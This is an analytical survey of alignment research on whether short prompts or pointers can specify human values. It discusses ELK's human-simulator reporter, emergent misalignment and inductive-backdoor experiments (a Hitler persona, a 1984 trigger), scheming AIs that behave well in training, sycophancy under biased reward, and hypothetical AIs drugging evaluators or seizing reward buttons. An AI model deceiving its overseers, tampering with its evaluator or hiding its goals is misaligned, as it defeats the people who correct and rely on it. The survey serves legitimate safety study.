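All of these measurements are conditional on a model. By the chain rule, a bound on K(B) has to include K(W) as well as K(B|W), and Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a similar bound for their measure. In the 2023 experiment, K(B|W) may have been a few thousand bits, but the model's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The bound on K(B) is therefore close to 2.8 trillion bits, and the short constitution barely affects it, so short prompts cannot settle the complexity thesis by themselves.

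The same kinds of program do far worse without W. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave them a version of Olmo3-7B with random parameters, the best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. They could not measure how much information about maths the pretrained model contains, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without any model, and nobody knows how to do that for maths or for values.

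There is also a large gap between B and V. Tests in this area compare a model with what crowdworkers prefer now, or count how often it claims to want power. A model could do well on all of them by learning what current raters approve of, even if those raters would change their minds after reflection. Kundu and colleagues warn that removing the outward signs of a bad trait may not make a system safer, especially once systems can distinguish a stated objective from a hidden one. A further question is whether a model trained on a few examples generalizes as intended.

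Average scores can also make an instruction look more complete than it is. Suppose there are a million possible situations and a 1,000-bit instruction gets the model to act well in all but 1,000 of them, for a score of 99.9%. If the exceptions follow no pattern, specifying which situations they are takes about 11,400 bits, more than ten times the length of the original instruction. Complexity at 100% can therefore be much higher than complexity at 99.9%, and for values the exceptions may include the situations with the most at stake.

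Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in practice. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model. Their method gives only upper bounds, so a shorter program may exist, but they measured no reduction in program length from having the pretrained model at that score.

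Rare failures take a long description to specify, and they are also hard to find. If a model fails in one situation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Each trait test in the 2023 experiment was about that size.

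## Whether the simplest fit in a trained model is the intended one

A model can pass every test and still have learned the wrong rule, because many rules agree on any given set of examples and differ elsewhere. Simplicity partly determines which rule a model learns. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks learned simple functions early in training and more complicated ones later.

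Simplicity depends on the model that training starts from. If W is a pretrained model and T is a target that fits the examples, the relevant length is roughly K(T|W). This measure is loose because training adjusts parameters instead of searching through programs. A short pointer to V is therefore not enough. If V takes 50 bits given W, and another target that fits the same examples takes 30, training will probably find the 30-bit target.

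A bias towards simplicity can also correct people's mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 answers as good or bad and get 50 wrong at random. A rule that reproduces every label needs about 280 extra bits to specify which 50 are wrong, so the intended rule is much shorter. This may partly explain a 2023 result that Harris and colleagues discuss, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors. A simplicity bias is less likely to correct systematic mistakes. If the 50 wrong labels all went to answers that flattered the labeller, a rule could reproduce them with one short extra condition.

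### Translating or imitating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which the wrong rule may be shorter even if the labels contain no mistakes. In the example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

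To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would get all of these right:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into human terms.
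- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

When a theft is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The human simulator needn't want anything to behave this way, since reasoning as a person would may be simpler than finding the right way to extract the answer from the predictor. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* corrects the common misreading that the reporter might want to please people.

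The phrase "what these humans would conclude" has the same two readings. It could mean what they would conclude from the facts the AI knows, or from whatever the AI shows them.

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, a way to draw conclusions from it and instructions for extracting the video. Its length doesn't depend on the predictor's size. The direct translator maps the predictor's concepts to ours, so it is short if the two are similar. But if the predictor represents only atoms, or the fields physicists use to explain atoms, the translator needs a longer chain of definitions to report how many people are in a room. Christiano and colleagues don't think this example is realistic, but they expect large predictors to differ from people in messier ways that also make translation long. If the predictor has already learned to model people, the human simulator can reuse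 that model and be even shorter.

Harder training questions can rule out a reporter that simulates one human observer, but they may still leave one that simulates a more diligent observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and then labels what really happened. In their example, the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong. One that simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but would still miss a theft that no human could understand.

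### Changing the measure of simplicity

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties other than length, such as running time. The human simulator has to reason from the video to what happened, whereas the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The harder the reasoning, the more time this saves. They worry that the training questions might not be hard enough for the saving to matter. They consider this approach much more hopeful than their other attempts and leave open whether some clever set of questions would make it work.

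A related penalty favours reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's computation, before it has worked out the final video. This penalty fails in an imagined case where a robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. Once the robber controls the camera, it may be unclear whether the theft will happen, but it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can stop sooner than an honest one.

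In ARC's later contest for new proposals, some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person might believe. Its answers would vary widely without being any more honest.

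Another proposal measures size in logic gates, the basic components of a digital circuit. A short program can repeat one instruction a million times, but a circuit without loops needs a separate copy of the gates for each repetition. Counting gates therefore penalizes running time as well as length. A circuit prior gives more weight to smaller circuits, as the universal distribution does to shorter programs.

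The circuit distillation prior adds a credit for how much a reporter reveals about the predictor. Take the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still give the same answers on the training questions, and subtract its size from the reporter's. The direct translator depends on the whole predictor, M. The human simulator depends only on H, the part of M that models people. Writing c for the number of gates, the direct translator wins if:

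c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(M) − c(H)

For example, suppose the translator has 12 million gates, the simulator 5 million, M 10 million and H 2 million. A plain circuit prior would choose the simulator. With the credit, the translator scores 12 − 10 = 2 million and the simulator 5 − 2 = 3 million, so the translator has the lower score.

The credit also resists an obvious way to cheat. A simulator could check that the predictor contains particular gates and output nonsense if any are missing, so that it appears to depend on them. But each check adds at least one gate to the simulator and earns a credit of only one. The researchers who proposed the measure concede that a cleverer check might cover many gates at once, though they think one would be hard to construct. They also admit that the credit might be too small. If the translator in the example had 20 million gates, the measure would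 again favor the simulator. They suggest where to start on training a network with this measure, but give no method.

These proposals all try to make honesty the easiest option, but none includes a proof that it would succeed. The same difficulty applies to any short pointer whose interpreter can fit the examples by modelling the people who wrote them.

### What trained models report

There is some evidence that current models give informative answers to simple questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability predicts the model's behaviour compared with that inferred belief. In the best models, the stated probability retains over 90% of the belief's predictive power, while in weaker models it retains much less. This is good news for translation, but the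 test measures whether a report agrees with the model's other outputs, and all of those could reflect what people would say.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting the truth from a model when nobody can supply reliable labels. Some of the methods use no labels, while others train on easy questions and apply the result to hard ones. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem, after the researchers had added an irrelevant feature to one of them, chosen at random.

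When the added feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers think agreement lowered accuracy more because it stands out more among the model's internal features.

In another test, the methods had to label political statements as true or false. All but one family of methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. When the prompt asked for political leaning instead, every method's labels correctly matched leaning better than truth. So the word "true" in the prompt was not enough to select truth over a more prominent concept.

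The researchers also mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the values. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the maths accounted for no more than 60% of the variation in scores for any method that worked without the correct labels. At 50%, scores would vary equally on maths and values. A designer who asked such a system about values might get a confident answer even if its training had not settled the question.

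In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic tried to translate a model's internal state directly into English. They trained one copy of the model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers.

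The researchers tested whether the description meant what it appeared to mean by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits and carrots with mice and cheese, converted the edited description back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The edit successfully changed the rhyme about half the time.

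But the descriptions include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The training objective doesn't require words to have their ordinary meanings, because a private code would work just as well if the other copy could read it. To encourage ordinary meanings, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, then penalize large changes from that starting point. They had no direct way to check some descriptions, such as those about whether a model believes it is being tested, and could only test whether these varied as expected.

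### The research programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer concentrates on reporters. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an intermediate approach, which was to detect when a forecast that the diamond is safe arises for an unusual reason. ARC had mostly put this work on hold by 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda. The current plan is to explain how a network produces its behaviour, use the explanation to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, and train it until the estimate is low enough. Such an estimate would not depend on unobserved behaviour resembling behaviour in the tests.

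The work still involves description length, since the researcher's best guess is that good explanations of a network are certain kinds of compression. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has an enormous network that can be described briefly by giving the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description takes a very long time to run, so ARC may also need a series of longer descriptions that run faster. The researcher says that these ideas are half-baked and that ARC has no non-trivial example it fully understands.

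Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that there are only "very crude tools to control how models generalize". He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals by then. A critic quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that a preference for simple explanations would reliably expose scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions than a year earlier, but did not promise that the answers are comforting.

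The plan also needs a definition of good outcomes to train towards, which the ARC researcher calls its most neglected part. In the version he finds most plausible, an AI would keep its user safe and leave hard questions to the user's future self. ARC's tools would still need a pointer to what that future self would judge, and the pointer must not give the AI a reason to influence that judgement.

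### Matching two sets of concepts

The diamond is a convenient example because people agree about what one is. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers what happens when a pointer refers to something that exists only in a person's picture of the world. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, and would not be satisfied by a false belief that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

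Wentworth claims that people's values take latent variables as inputs. These are things that a world model infers and the senses don't detect directly, such as trees, other people and their happiness. People care about the actual state of these things, even if they never find out about it. An AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures may therefore misjudge their values. If the person ranks a world low when the pictures show news of mass graves, but not when the pictures leave out the killings, the AI may infer that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

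This repeats the human simulator's mistake, because the AI serves the person's estimate of something instead of the thing itself. To avoid it, the AI has to identify which parts of its own world model correspond to the person's concepts. If it adopts the person's world model wholesale, its predictions will share that model's errors, but the person's values may not be defined if it uses only its own.

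Matching a person's concepts to the AI's adds to the pointer's length. Let h be the concepts in the person's world model and W the AI's world model. The phrase refers to values defined over h, so K(V|W, D) includes the bits needed to translate h into W, unless W or the data already supplies the translation. A commenter on Wentworth's essay adds that the right translation depends on what the person would want. People have had to decide before what to do when something they valued turned out not to exist, and the commenter would like an AI to learn which ways of deciding they endorse, so the translation would depend partly on people's reflection.

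### The case for natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world largely determines which high-level concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at many of the same ones. In his example, an observer who examines one tree learns something about others, and an alien or an AI could discover this pattern too. If most of our concepts are like this, the translation from h to W is short.

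Wentworth applies the natural abstraction hypothesis to the inputs of human values, and is agnostic about whether the values themselves are a natural abstraction. He once gave about 70% to the hypothesis and the claim about inputs together, and later raised this to at least 85%. Both figures are much higher than the roughly 10% chance he gives in *Alignment By Default* that current methods will produce aligned AI without any special effort. A model could have exactly our concepts of friendship and pain without any reason to promote one and prevent the other.

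Experiments on whether models converge have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations were often very close to the other model's actual embeddings, with a similarity of up to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This would be hard to explain if each model organised language in its own way.

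However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that common measures of similarity between networks' representations rise with network size even when the representations have not converged. Correcting for this removes much of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remains.

Agreement between models about which concepts are close together is encouraging for concepts like trees, but it is weaker evidence about values. Two models might agree that persuasion is close to manipulation but disagree about which conversations count as which. Canavan and colleagues' results also show that a model having a concept isn't enough to ensure that a method will select it. With the right labels, a simple probe can often find truth in a model's internal state, but methods without those labels kept selecting something else.

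### Goals held by reference

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, describe two ways training could give a system the goal its designers intend. Training could write the goal into the system's parameters separately, or it could make the system refer to a description of the goal that its world model already contains. Referring to the existing description avoids storing the same information twice. *Convergence of abstractions* presents this as an opportunity, because if a world model represents human values accurately enough, one could build a fairly simple optimizer that points to that representation.

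A reference makes other goals short as well. Without a world model, a goal such as "maximize the approval of the people who grade this answer" would need definitions of people, approval and grading. A model that has learned to predict human text already has all three. The reference is also tiny compared with the model. A 50-bit reference can distinguish about 10^15 concepts, and a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 1.6×10^13 bits, 320 billion times the length of the reference. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a similar calculation to argue that differences in simplicity between goals are probably small compared with everything else a model has to store.

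That weakens the argument that simplicity favours scheming, which was Carlsmith's subject, but it equally weakens the hope that simplicity favours the intended goal. Suppose a reference to the intended goal takes 30 bits. There could be a billion other references of the same length. Training quickly excludes most of them. A system that wanted to maximize the number of lampposts, for example, would give bad answers. The references that remain lead to the same behaviour on the training examples. These may include what people want, what they say they want and what their graders reward, and no number of examples on which all three agree can show which one the system has.

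Christiano thinks penalizing bad behaviour may not separate them either. In *Returning to ARC*, he worries that a system that seeks reward could just try harder to avoid the penalty. A system with an ambitious goal of its own might look even better, because it would do whatever made people willing to deploy it widely. He adds that current systems mostly focus on the immediate task. Trained systems also may not have anything as tidy as a goal that refers to a concept, and Carlsmith doubts that people do.

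### How models complete a small set of examples

Researchers can test which completion is simplest for a model by training it on a narrow set of examples and observing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

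The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that harms people". The result suggests that the model had already learned something close to the broad rule in pretraining and that further training only had to select it, even though a programmer might consider the narrow rule simpler.

A control experiment supports this. When the user in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not have the same effect. The request made writing the code helpful, so the code was no longer evidence of an assistant that harms people.

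*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules more directly. The researchers trained models to give bad advice in one area, such as medicine. A model could learn to give bad advice in that area alone, but only when the researchers added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it learned the general rule. The general rule also fitted the training examples better for a parameter change of the same size, and small disturbances to the parameters damaged it less.

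The model has a concept of "give bad advice". Restricting it to "give bad advice about medicine only" adds a condition, which takes extra bits to describe but does not fit the examples any better. The same would be true of good advice, so designers may need fewer examples to make a model honest everywhere than to make it honest only about medicine, provided that honesty is the concept the model selects.

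*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where the selected concept is harder to guess. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to use outdated names from a nineteenth-century book for 208 bird species. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A historical period is a single concept in its world model, and the old names all belong to it.

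In another, they trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and true of many people, but together they matched Hitler, and the model took on his persona and views. Ninety facts can easily supply the 33 or so bits needed to single out one person among billions. The list worked very well as a pointer, since the model filled in a whole biography from it. The views that make the result dangerous came from the model, as none of them were in the list.

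Designers can influence the completion by describing the examples as well as supplying them. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles and stated the slant in each prompt. When they later asked for an unbiased article, which the training had not included, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions. Before any of this training, the model was even-handed 82% of the time.

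In their other experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge users' answers to simple sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the test prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model's rate of wrongly agreeing averaged 21.6%, down from 47.9% without descriptions. The model responded strongly to the description in six of nine runs, but remained as sycophantic as before in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the model learned different rules from the same description and reward.

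A completion that looks right can still depend on something nobody thought to test. In another experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the original film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, although the training examples contained none of them. The model had already learned that the same character was a killer in 1984, and the date was enough to select that version.

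## Whether language models have answered the complexity argument

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made one part of alignment look easier than researchers at MIRI had suggested. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett saw this as progress on the value identification problem, MIRI's term for giving a machine a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from worthless ones. He expected that models would soon do this about as reliably as people.

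Barnett claimed that GPT-4 gave its value judgments openly, so a program could request one and use the answer. He distinguished this from understanding alone, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Let V_now be the function that scores outcomes as an average person would score them today. The question "How good is this outcome?" is 25 characters, or 200 bits of plain text, and a program that sends it to a model W needs only a few more lines. If Barnett is right, K(V_now|W) is at most a few thousand bits. He proposed using the model's answers as a reward for training an AI agent. He gave this general strategy more than a 50% chance of working, provided someone also found a way to make the agent's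 goals carry over to new situations as intended.

### A device without an interpreter

One of Barnett's examples of the older view was Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that changes the odds of events by resetting time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone tosses a fair coin and the pump resets time with a probability of 99% after heads and 1% after tails, the odds of tails go from even to 99 to 1.

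In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump takes no instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. The user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a rule against explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

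The pump can match a face, but it contains no concept of health, fear, or what the user meant. The user has to supply all of that, so the relevant description length is close to K(V) on a plain machine. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The pump has one crude pointer to the user's judgement: it strongly avoids any outcome in which the user presses an Emergency Regret Button. If a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button, the pump registers no regret, because the pointer refers to the button.

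The essay also describes a genie that shares all the user's criteria, so a very short wish is enough. The user can ask it to do whatever they should wish for, or say nothing. This is the interpreter reply again, since K(V|genie) is close to zero only because the genie already contains V. GPT-4's good answers are therefore consistent with the essay. They are also weak evidence about K(V), because a model perhaps a thousand times the size of the human genome has room for very complex values.

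In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, which people had been citing as proof that he once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called this false, and pointed out that an essay about what AI can't do would have used an AI as its example. The essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI has to be made to want.

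In a later comment, he estimated that between a hundred and a billion bits have to get into the system's preferences, and used 13,333 as an example. He doesn't argue in the essay that putting them there is hard. His argument would still hold if people could type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers by hand.

Barnett replied that he had never made the mistake the note describes. He thought a usable value function would also make it simpler to get an AI to want the right thing. The AI would only have to want a high score from that function, and pointing to the function takes very few bits.

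Yudkowsky answered that a perfect evaluator might help with some approaches, but nobody can attach a function directly to an AI's motives. The function has to exist somewhere in the world, for example as a person pressing a button. An AI that experimented would find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, worked just as well. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the evaluator, partly because judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one.

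### What the genie knows

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made an earlier version of this point in a 2013 essay, with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous, and that if an AI could tell them apart, its programmers could just instruct it to do what they meant.

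Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its programmers meant. But he imagined it growing out of a much simpler program, the seed, which rewrites itself to serve whatever goal the programmers gave it. If that goal doesn't refer to what the programmers meant, the superintelligence has no reason to act on its understanding of them. The programmers also can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because they need the seed to create it.

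So K(V|W) could be almost zero for the finished system even if its goal had nothing to do with V. The essay allows one way to avoid this, which is to find code that makes an AI care about its programmers' real intentions. Bensinger thought finding that code would solve the whole problem.

Language models learned what ordinary ethical words mean long before anyone had to worry about a superintelligence, and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had predicted this. Designers can now refer to a system's understanding while they can still correct it, which Bensinger's programmers could not do. Yudkowsky counts the central role of language models as a small reason for optimism, but he thinks the opacity of neural networks is a much bigger reason for pessimism.

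Several people in the discussion objected that models already do more than understand, since they usually carry out an instruction as the user intended, and that it is hard to say what further evidence would show that they care. One of MIRI's defenders granted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, with goals that hold up in new situations and under much stronger optimization.

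Every week for about a year, the writer Gwern asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and almost every time it rhymed. When he complained, it could correctly identify the rhyming words, but then it wrote another rhyming poem. A much weaker model without the same training from human feedback could write unrhymed poems easily. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to fail at this, and a later version sometimes succeeded. The request takes only a few words, and the model had the concept of rhyme, but training had made it likely to rhyme anyway.

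### Present judgement or reflection

One commenter thought the two sides were defining "human values" differently. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked (V_now), while MIRI meant the outcome of an idealized process of reflection such as coherent extrapolated volition (V_ref). Asking GPT-4 or a random person is enough to get V_now, but the commenter thought working out V_ref would need new concepts and arguments and be about as hard as original science.

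Part of the dispute was therefore over what "values" meant, since K(V_now|W) can be small even if nobody has a usable way to get from W to V_ref. The older texts don't consistently use either sense. The 2007 essay refers to "all the judgments you would make", which Barnett reasonably took to mean judgements already contained in a person's brain. But in an Arbital passage he cited, the goal is a function that outputs "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", and the passage then turns to coherent extrapolated volition.

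Whether V_now is good enough is a substantive question. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky had set a much lower standard elsewhere, asking only for an AI that wouldn't almost certainly "disassemble literally everyone". An average person's judgement easily meets that standard.

Nate Soares questioned why a model's ordinary ethical competence should count as evidence. A model may correctly recommend, for example, calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thinks the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and he doesn't think people can do that directly either.

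A made-up example shows why he might want a stricter test. Suppose V_now wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent. Someone who considers ten plans will almost certainly not encounter a misrated one. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand misrated plans, and will choose one if it outscores every good plan.

Barnett asked for a prediction of some moral reflection that people could do and models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with something like coherent extrapolated volition. He doubted that models would manage this soon, but said the test was only loosely related to the ability he had in mind. It would measure whether a model can invent a pointer, which is different from whether its own judgements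 are safe to maximize.

Soares was closer to Barnett on pointers than the argument suggests. He wrote that indirection is probably the right high-level answer to the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer. But he worried that pointing at a model's imperfect picture of a human could have very different results from pointing at a careful human, because small errors about how people do philosophy would compound. He estimated that choosing what to optimize for is less than 20% of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to pursue any chosen target.

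### Getting it into the motives

Another critic observed that a very short program can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody thinks this makes alignment easier. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the telephone would be slower than the AI and would know too little about its plans, whereas a language model could share the AI's own knowledge and reasoning. This is a fair reply to the analogy and explains why a built-in evaluator would be more useful, but it doesn't explain how to make the AI act on the evaluator's answers.

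One commenter illustrated the gap with a hypothetical example about growing meat in a vat. Alice needs a cell line with about 500 particular gene variants, but her methods for selecting cells keep producing cancer-like growths. Bob has a computer file that scores how well any genome suits this purpose. He says the target is now simple because a program can refer to it with a single function call. Alice replies that her cells don't run programs. She can use the file to identify the variants she wants, but she still has no way to put them into the cells.

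A short pointer is therefore useful only if training can make a system's goal refer to what the pointer picks out. Another participant objected that AI designers are no longer in a position like Alice's, because they have several plausible ways to direct a system using concepts it has already learned. The steering experiments with short constitutions support that objection for present behaviour.

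The quantities in the dispute are easier to compare side by side:

| Quantity | What GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|
| K(V), the length of human values on a plain machine | Very little, because the model is so large |
| The length of V_now given the model | Short, if average human accuracy is enough |
| The length of V_ref given the model | Unknown, and nobody could check a candidate |
| The bits training must supply to make a system's goal refer to either function | Some evidence from good behaviour, whose meaning is disputed |

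K(V) matters less to the last row than one might expect. If nothing steered an AI's goal, the chance of hitting a particular 100-bit target would be about 2^−100. The chance of hitting a 13,333-bit target would be even smaller, but both are effectively zero. A commenter used this reasoning to argue that Yudkowsky's conclusion barely depends on values being complex. If training does steer the goal, 13,333 bits may not be many, since ratings of a million answers can supply up to a million bits, although these might not be the bits needed to specify V.

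Kokotajlo pressed Barnett on which goal his proposed agent would learn. It might try to produce:

- outcomes that the evaluator rates as good;
- outcomes that the evaluator would rate as good if nobody had tampered with it;
- outcomes that are good.

Barnett chose the middle option, with some hesitation. Kokotajlo then imagined the agent reading a paper that contains harmful text which the evaluator mistakenly scores very highly. The evaluator is working normally, so an agent with Barnett's goal would have a reason to output the text. Ordinary training examples would rarely distinguish the three goals. Barnett had assumed this problem was solved, and Kokotajlo thought this assumed away nearly all of the alignment problem.

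MIRI's defenders had a further reason to expect trouble, similar to Yudkowsky's point that a self-improving AI will correct its beliefs about physics but not its goal. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can behave perfectly during training if it believes pleasing its trainers will help it do so, which leaves training nothing to correct. A critic replied that trainers can reward good conduct in as many examples as they like, and that training then penalises wrong preferences just as much as wrong beliefs. This reply holds only for preferences that show up in behaviour during training.

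### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth.

The book's online supplement accepts much of the argument for pointers. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that loading all of humanity's preferences into an AI can be no harder than giving it a goal that "points at" humanity and what people are trying to do. Nobody would have to identify and weight every desire. They think people could, in principle, solve this one day.

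Yudkowsky and Soares add that the indirect route avoids only one difficulty, the large number of separate preferences. Designers still need the right notions of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do, and both are full of value judgements. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might count nematodes as people, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever. They think it matters much more that an AI lets people correct their mistakes, and they call the whole proposal a pipe dream with current methods.

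So their disagreement with Barnett is now about whether training can install a pointer, not about whether a pointer could be shorter than a list of values, which they may never have disputed. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from the supplement, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its instructions were not to avoid claims that were "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". It later called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that changing the instructions hadn't worked and that the problem was in the underlying model. This is good evidence that a sentence can select something its author didn't intend, but weaker evidence about the model's goals.

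Barnett, now writing with Erdil and Besiroglu at the AI company Mechanize, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book offers little evidence for its conclusion. The three interpret episodes like Grok's as recognizably human failures, whereas the book's argument requires strange, inhuman drives. They also cite the steady improvement in safety from GPT-1 to GPT-5. One reader on LessWrong responded that even if people get better at aligning weak models, they still get only one critical try with a powerful one.

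Both sides also argue about evolution. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, Soares answered with the book's comparison between training and natural selection. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Barnett and his co-authors reply that training adjusts a network's individual parameters, which gives designers much finer control than selection among genomes.

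In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith raises a different objection to the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Carlsmith accepts that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that learning these concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

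Carlsmith also accepts that nearly right values could be disastrous in an AI that would reshape the whole future to suit its own long-term goals. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this can tolerate more error. To illustrate with figures that are not Carlsmith's, if one candidate set of motives in a thousand were safe enough, designers would need only about 10 bits of selection to find one, compared with about 50 bits if only one in 10^15 were. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.

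Barnett's original evidence was that GPT-4 generally did what people meant. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, write that no major benchmark measures this. They propose measuring how far AI systems fall short of the understanding a friend shows when asked for coffee. The person asking doesn't have to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. A good score would support Barnett's claim about V_now. To answer Yudkowsky and Soares, the test would also have to include situations where the system could gain by ignoring what people meant.
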